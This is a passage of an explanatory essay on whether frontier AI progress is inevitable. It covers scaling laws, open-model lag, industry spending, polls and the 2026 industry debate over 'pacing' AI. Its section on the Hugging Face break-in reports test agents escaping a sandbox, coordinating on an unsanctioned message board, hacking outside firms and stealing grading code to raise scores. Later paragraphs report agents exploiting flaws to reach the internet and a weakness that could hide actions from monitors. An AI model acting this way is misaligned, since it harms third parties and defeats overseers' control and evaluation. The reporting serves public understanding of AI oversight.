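Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The size of their error is called the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, who mostly worked at OpenAI, published measurements of how the loss falls as developers use larger models, more text and more computing power ("compute"). When nothing else held the models back, the loss followed a simple curve:

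L(C) = L₀ × (C / C₀)^(−0.05)

Here C is the compute used in training, C₀ is the compute used for a starting model, and L₀ is that model's loss. The small exponent means each improvement costs many times more than the one before. The table applies the formula to an imaginary model that costs $1 million to train, assuming chip prices and methods stay the same.

| Compute | Loss compared with the first model | Cost |
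|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | $1 million |
| 10× | 89% | $10 million |
| 100× | 79% | $100 million |
| 1,000× | 71% | $1 billion |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | $1 trillion |

In practice, chips and methods improve, so the cost rises more slowly. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they used. They trained a model a quarter of the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, and it performed better with about the same compute. They also added a minimum error to the formula, since nobody could predict every word that people write.

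A scaling law forecasts roughly what loss a model will probably reach if somebody spends a given amount on training it. The forecast doesn't oblige anyone to spend the money. But it let scientists tell a sponsor roughly what the next sum would achieve, which Lighthill's contemporaries couldn't do. This probably made large investments much easier to justify, and it is one way that scientific momentum can attract money.

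But the investors did not know what a lower loss would be useful for. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of several of its models on the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results when the company's researchers tried it on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss.

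Models also kept improving when their loss barely fell. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still improved a great deal, mainly because of what OpenAI did after the initial training, including teaching them to reason step by step. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, so loss may have changed more than it appears to. But Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. When gains from initial training slowed, developers found other ways to improve their models,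 which required both new ideas and a decision to fund them.

### Rivals and followers

Supporters of the momentum view can point to the two-year gap that Barnett and colleagues estimated between affordable compute and GPT-4, and to how quickly competitors match each new model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Anthropic released a model of similar ability a year later. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by November 2026 the leading companies' best models, at comparable settings, were tied at 62 points on a widely used index.

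This is good evidence that no single company is irreplaceable now. It is weaker evidence of multiple discovery, because the companies are not independent. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, researchers move between firms, and most firms built on the same published papers. Each company also sees what its rivals' models can do, and knowing that something works saves a lot of effort. Soviet physicists had the same advantage after the Americans exploded a hydrogen bomb.

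Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each major open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models had started out between 71 and 130 days behind.

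Other measurements give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can train their models, on purpose or by accident, to do well on public tests. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. Overall, followers seem to be three to ten months behind the best public models.

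These figures measure how long it takes to catch up with a model that already exists and that customers can use. They don't establish that others would overtake the leaders within months of a pause, although people often use them to argue this and conclude that a pause would achieve little. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says many people credit distillation for much of the Chinese labs' progress, though several of the labs deny it. The article also suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because American companies are guarding their models' outputs more closely and US export rules are making chips harder to rent.

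The more followers depend on the leaders, the more they would slow down if the leaders did. The lag in months doesn't show how dependent they are, and neither side of the argument has a good estimate of how much the followers copy.

### Better algorithms and what they cost

The strongest recent evidence for scientific momentum came from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building and training models, has been the main source of recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that were the best in the world at something when released. McCandlish, now also at Anthropic, said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家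 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same ability, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. For example, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, beat an earlier system at translating English into French with 61 times less compute.

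Some ideas are valuable only to people who can spend a lot. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the transformer with an older type of network at different scales. Using the transformer was worth a sixfold increase in compute at about 10¹⁵ calculations and a 28-fold increase at 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated to the scale at which Google introduced the transformer in 2017 and estimated a gain of about 91-fold. A laboratory with a small budget would have seen an improvement, but not one that would obviously transform the field.

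Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect matters less for the companies' own figures, because they probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow that much in between. That may well be right about the measurements, but over ten years the two kinds of progress are hard to separate.

Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, because they test each idea by training models with it. The limit of 10²⁶ calculations applies to one training run and excludes the experiments that came before it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about 90 times the 2023 rate, and it pays for far more than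 a few inexpensive training runs. Most of a field's recent gains can therefore come from ideas that took vast sums to find.

AI now does part of AI research, which could make the field much more self-propelling than any earlier science. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had unusual access to the company and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

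Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute speeds up progress too. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI quadruples the labour but compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. It becomes four times as fast only if the company also quadruples its compute. Taking the added compute into account, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. The exact exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on them.

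OpenAI's account of its own recent progress is similar. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. He also thinks AI could bring about a sudden series of advances in training as soon as 2027. If this happens, each generation of models will do much of the designing of the next, which will be a much better example for the argument from momentum than any so far. People will still have to supply the electricity and chips, but very few will have to agree to the research itself.

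### Decisions along the way

In a May 2015 email that later became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, so that it could pursue AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a profit.

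This was the replacement argument again. People who had decided that competition was unavoidable created one more serious competitor to Google's AI labs. OpenAI's founding is an example of a pattern that Fisher and Severini describe in general terms. Donors gave the nonprofit roughly $130 million in its early years, far too little for the computers it wanted, so in 2019 its leaders set up a company that could take money from investors. Some of the employees who left over the next two years founded Anthropic, partly because they worried about how OpenAI handled safety.

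In 2017 Google let eight of its researchers publish the full transformer design, and within a year OpenAI had used it to build the first GPT model. Google could have kept the design secret, as companies now do with many of their methods. Other groups were working on related ideas and would probably have found something similar, though it is hard to say when. Scientific momentum alone does not easily explain why OpenAI was the first to scale the design to the size of GPT-3, in 2020. Google had the invention, the staff and more computers than almost anyone, but OpenAI's leaders were more willing to bet that models would keep improving with scale.

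The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 probably affected the pace of the field more than either of these. The science behind it was not new, and OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models for months. Google had kept its own chatbot mostly inside the company. Anthropic also had one, and says it held it back partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI put ChatGPT online for free, and about 100 million people were using it two months later. Google then hurried to release a rival, and Microsoft invested much more in OpenAI.

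Three companies had similar chatbots, so one of them would surely have released a version within a year or two. The decision to release changed the timing more than the outcome. But it set off the spending that followed, and a two-year delay would have given governments and safety researchers time to prepare before most of that money arrived.

### The scale of the spending

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment, most of it related to AI. That was more than double what they spent in the same quarter a year earlier and almost as much as they spent in all of 2024. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts their spending at 2.3% of US GDP over the first nine months of the year, and says that the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the broadband boom were much smaller. The only comparable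 case may be the railway boom after the Civil War.

Until recently these companies could pay for all this from their own profits. Now Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle spend more on capital than their businesses bring in, so they have to persuade lenders and shareholders to provide the rest. After studying Anthropic's plans in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) thinks that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on growth. But investors have shown some signs of hesitation. OpenAI hoped for $30 billion in its latest fundraising round and got $11 billion.

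Revenue has also grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Understanding AI puts annualised revenue for the whole industry at $345 billion in October. The five big companies were then spending about $920 billion a year, 2.7 times as much. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for years and some do other work, but it means today's customers are paying for only part of what the industry is building. Investors are paying for the rest because they expect far more revenue later.

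No legislature voted on most of this money. Congress ended the American supersonic airliner program in 1971 by refusing to fund it, but the AI companies' directors and investors can continue without a legislature's approval as long as they can get land, power and chips.

### Use, opinion and votes

Social demand for AI looks enormous or weak depending on the measure. OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and Google's and Meta's chatbots have about a billion users each. Few technologies have spread so fast. This is much better evidence of demand than the airlines' reservations for supersonic planes, because these people are using the product.

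Only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's users, pay for a subscription. The others get some value from it, but we don't know how much. Business spending is a clearer sign of demand. Among 85,000 customers of the payments company Ramp, 45% pay for Anthropic's services, though that share has barely grown since July. But Anthropic customers who bought something in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

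Opinion polls suggest nearly the opposite. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all. Many candidates for Congress also campaigned against data centres.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A woman can use ChatGPT at work every day, think the technology is changing too fast for her children's schools, and vote against a data centre that would raise her electricity bill. She uses ChatGPT because it helps her, and she may feel she has little choice if her colleagues use it too. But she would pay the higher bill even if she never used AI, just as people in Oklahoma City had to live with the sonic booms.

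The ballots are weak evidence of what voters think about AI itself. Voters complained mainly about electricity prices, water and pollution, and many would probably have objected to a steelworks too. The votes also took place where people were already unhappy enough to put the question on a ballot. A no vote in one town mostly moves the data centre elsewhere, unless a great many towns vote the same way. The poll covers the whole country, but "too fast" could mean that people want a halt or only a somewhat slower pace.

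### Demand for superintelligence

Nobody can buy superintelligence yet, so we cannot tell from sales whether people want it. A company that pays for a coding assistant wants its software written sooner, but some of its money goes to building more powerful successors. The Swedish site Dagens PS, in *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), cites a Financial Times report that only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing capacity serves paying customers, while the rest goes to research and training new models.

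Customers keep choosing the newest and most capable model, which the companies can cite as evidence that people want progress. These choices show that customers want the next improvement, but not that they want every later one. Similarly, the fact that passengers liked jets in 1960 didn't mean they wanted an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound.

When pollsters ask directly about superintelligence, they find little enthusiasm. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of American voters said that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and the rest were unsure. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

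Both organisations campaign for stricter rules on AI, and the wording of the questions may have favoured their position. Few people will say that they want something before it is proven safe, and respondents did not have to weigh the danger against a cure for cancer or consider what the United States should do if China went ahead. If the questions had mentioned a rival, the answers might have been as mixed as those Americans gave about the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

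## The 2026 debate over slowing frontier AI

At the start of 2026, leaders of AI companies said that no developer could risk slowing down alone. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed work on their most capable models, and both wanted limits that would bind their rivals too. People in the industry called this "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing frontier AI without stopping it. The year therefore tests one version of the inevitability claim, that competition prevents any developer from holding back.

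### A withdrawn pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dangerous models. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

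The usual replacement argument is that refusing to build something is pointless. Anthropic went further and said that refusing could do harm. That claim is convincing only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and Anthropic made that judgment itself.

In a January essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", a line quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He argued that even if all companies in democratic countries agreed to slow down, authoritarian countries would keep going.

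Yet Anthropic began holding back its Mythos model in the same month that it said it could not promise to pause. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents escaped the locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to get a higher score. OpenAI revealed this on July 21, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

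METR found in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, five agents also got into the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

Nobody was hurt in the break-in and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm would do if it behaved as badly. Amodei (2026) estimated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a guess about future models, but the break-in was already good evidence that a leading developer could lose control of its agents in an environment meant to contain them.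 Amodei also wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start another AI company.

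The signers asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Axios described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that everyone slowed down. If the AI companies are in this position, promises to slow down will fail unless somebody punishes those who break them.

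But several AI leaders say they have different preferences. Someone who thinks a race could end in catastrophe may want to slow down as long as rivals do too, and may race only out of fear that they won't. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which reliable ways of checking on rivals can largely replace the punishment used to enforce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. A company can easily claim to have these preferences, though, and outsiders can judge that claim only by what the company does when slowing down is expensive.

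### Pauses at OpenAI and an essay from Anthropic

The point in the future that OpenAI had mentioned came within three weeks. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause: the break-in, and early evidence that the next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring of agents, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

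In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His two reasons were the break-in and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believed that with current models to study, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

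The essay has a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would probably need to help, since competitors that agree to limit what they make may be breaking competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

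In January Amodei had treated the second step as futile because authoritarian countries would not take part. By September he thought it was worth taking, although the third step might be much harder. He now thought the danger was greater, which made a delay more valuable even if only some countries observed it. He had not found a new way to make China cooperate.

Sam Altman largely agreed two days later. He wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", and said progress would still be rapid, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. But he accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI could, and he thought companies should start without waiting for a law. OpenAI was already writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work would be safe, before each reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much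 more capable.

Within about a week, OpenAI again suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed both on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet.

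OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred the training runs from the internet. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* notes that METR and Redwood Research, another group of AI safety researchers, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

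Amodei had written that the question about slowing down was always how developers would use the extra time. OpenAI used its 11-day pause to find and block ways its models could escape. That is a useful result for so little time, but it concerned containment, which engineers can test directly. Checking whether a model has the right aims is harder and would probably take much longer.

### Two proposals on one day

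On November 30 Amodei published a second essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law with five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
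- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without people.
- Developers could not train or release models beyond certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match.

The speed limit would be a waiting period before developers could use a model that advances the frontier in research on making future models more capable. Anthropic had already decided to wait 14 days after training such a model, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares this to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

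How much this would slow research depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a company trains a new frontier-advancing model every 120 days. A 14-day wait would keep each model out of capability research for about 12% of its time as the newest model, and a 60–90-day wait would do so for 50–75%. The company could still use its older models during the wait, so research would not slow by the same percentage.

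Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft and better alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argued that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it had the right values. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

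Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss from the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^(loss)

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. At a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a figure that developers agree not to go below until they can monitor their models well enough. Pachocki had proposed this on November 22. One milestone he had in mind was a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write out, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

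Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without lowering its perplexity.

OpenAI's history supports him, since a limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have constrained its progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Kaplan's company relies on the same kinds of training, and any measure would favour some developers over others. But OpenAI had also proposed other tests, so the two companies disagree more about how to measure a limit than about whether to have one.

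They disagree more about who should enforce it. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't. Of these omissions, the lack of checks is the most serious in an assurance game.

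### The case against slowing down

President Trump said on September 29 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that he did not expect there to be a second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). He favours light regulation of AI and fast construction of data centres. If he is right that there will be no second place, giving up even a small lead could be a terrible mistake.

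The most serious argument against pacing is that China could catch up, and Amodei accepts much of it. He writes that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up 12–23% of that lead, and a year's pause would use up all of it.

However, Chinese developers would probably lose some time too, since many people think they learn a lot from American models. The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could safely wait alone, but that is a reason to keep a delay short rather than to rule one out. Trump's view of AI development as a race also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If Amodei is right that current methods might not control a much stronger system, winning the race could be as dangerous as losing it.

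Other critics suspect the companies of protecting their market. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring officials into writing rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. He cited Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that the staff were worried but called the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

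Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a startup that makes AI video tools, objected to Amodei's November plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow will let those companies keep newcomers out.

Le Pogam's objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Audits and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so even a rule proposed in good faith could protect the leaders. But the waiting period would apply only when a company trained a model that advanced the frontier, so it would restrain the leaders most and help others catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for that part of the law.

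### What governments did

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the term he had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

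The accord is voluntary and does not limit speed. When asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump said the AI executives "love" America (The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Still, independent auditors are a first step towards the checks that any agreement on pacing would need.

After a summit in September, the US government also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he did not say what these would be. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

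Meanwhile the United States tried to slow Chinese AI directly. Since November 19, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rules close a route that Chinese developers used to access Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

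If that forecast is right, governments can greatly change the speed of AI development when they want to. The chip rules could also make an American slowdown less risky by giving American companies a longer lead, and so more time to work on safety. But the rules may make China less willing to negotiate a slowdown, and the companies are not obliged to use the extra time for safety.

On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact is a proposal for talks, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

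The most forceful US response to the break-in came from California. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A large penalty would give every developer a financial reason to be careful, even without a law on the pace of development.

### What the delays cost

By early December, no government had legally required an American company to slow its frontier research. The companies had chosen their own delays, and most were short. The table shows the three delays that affected training.

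| Delay | What stopped | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs; OpenAI announced Astra in early September |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 |
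| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller experiments; Anthropic released two models on November 9, and Google released one on November 18 |

The case in the second row comes closest to fitting the replacement argument. OpenAI paused, and two days later Anthropic, which had just called for a slowdown, released Opus 5.5. Anthropic had surely finished training the model before the pause began, so it was not taking advantage of the pause. But its customers could still choose a new Claude model while OpenAI's researchers waited.

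The delays did require sacrifices. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Brockman said the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the break-in (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). Skilled researchers are scarce, so these moves are better evidence of sacrifice than a statement of principle would be.

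Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining, and that the company will decide for itself when it is ready. Anthropic had listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public. This makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. It also means that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public as an example of responsible leadership.

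Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. But the price would probably not have risen so much if shareholders had expected the delay to do serious damage.

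Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which could prove more expensive. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so it had new products to sell, and the cost will depend on how long the pause lasts. Google has meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

### Speed as a choice

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence was an inherent part of the world's technological path. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, they thought that stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, a position that makes sense only if people can choose not to build it.

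They have changed their minds less than this suggests, though. The 2023 post also proposed that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still aim to build much more powerful systems. Amodei still thinks the world can't stop AI, but he treats its speed as something companies and governments can decide.

The events of 2026 refute the simplest claim, that no developer can hold back while others continue. OpenAI held back twice, and Anthropic did so with Mythos and again with its next model. OpenAI's pauses were weak tests because its models had just broken out of their test environments. Any company might stop work to fix a fault that could bring lawsuits and lose customers, without giving up the technology. Anthropic's delay of pretraining is a better test because no incident forced it, but it lasts only six weeks.

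Competition also influenced how the companies held back. They paused for days or weeks, kept smaller experiments going and continued to sell their latest models. In November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Both companies want common rules, partly so that caution does not put them at a disadvantage.

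Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. By then its newest public models will be two months old, and Google and OpenAI may have released better ones. If Anthropic waits longer anyway, it will be much harder to argue that competition leaves developers no choice.

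## Why some technologies were built and others were not

We can now compare the cases on the five questions set out at the start.

| Case | How ready was the science? | Who wanted it? | Who decided? | What happened? | What would probably have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium process, telephone | Ready | Manufacturers, telegraph companies | Inventors and their backers | At least two people invented each | Someone else would have done it soon |
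| Hydrogen bomb | No workable design until 1951 | Some scientists, the armed forces, most of the public | Truman and a few officials | The United States tested one in 1952 | Both sides would have had it a few years later |
| American supersonic airliner | Nearly ready, apart from the boom | Governments, Boeing and its workers; few passengers | Congress, narrowly | Congress cancelled it; Concorde flew until 2003 | An expensive plane with few buyers |
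| Human cloning | Enough to attempt, not to do safely | Hardly anyone | Many governments and researchers | No known birth | Perhaps a few births, many failed pregnancies |
| Heritable editing | Enough to attempt, not to do safely | Some families, several companies | He Jiankui, then courts and governments | Three children, then a halt | More births by now |
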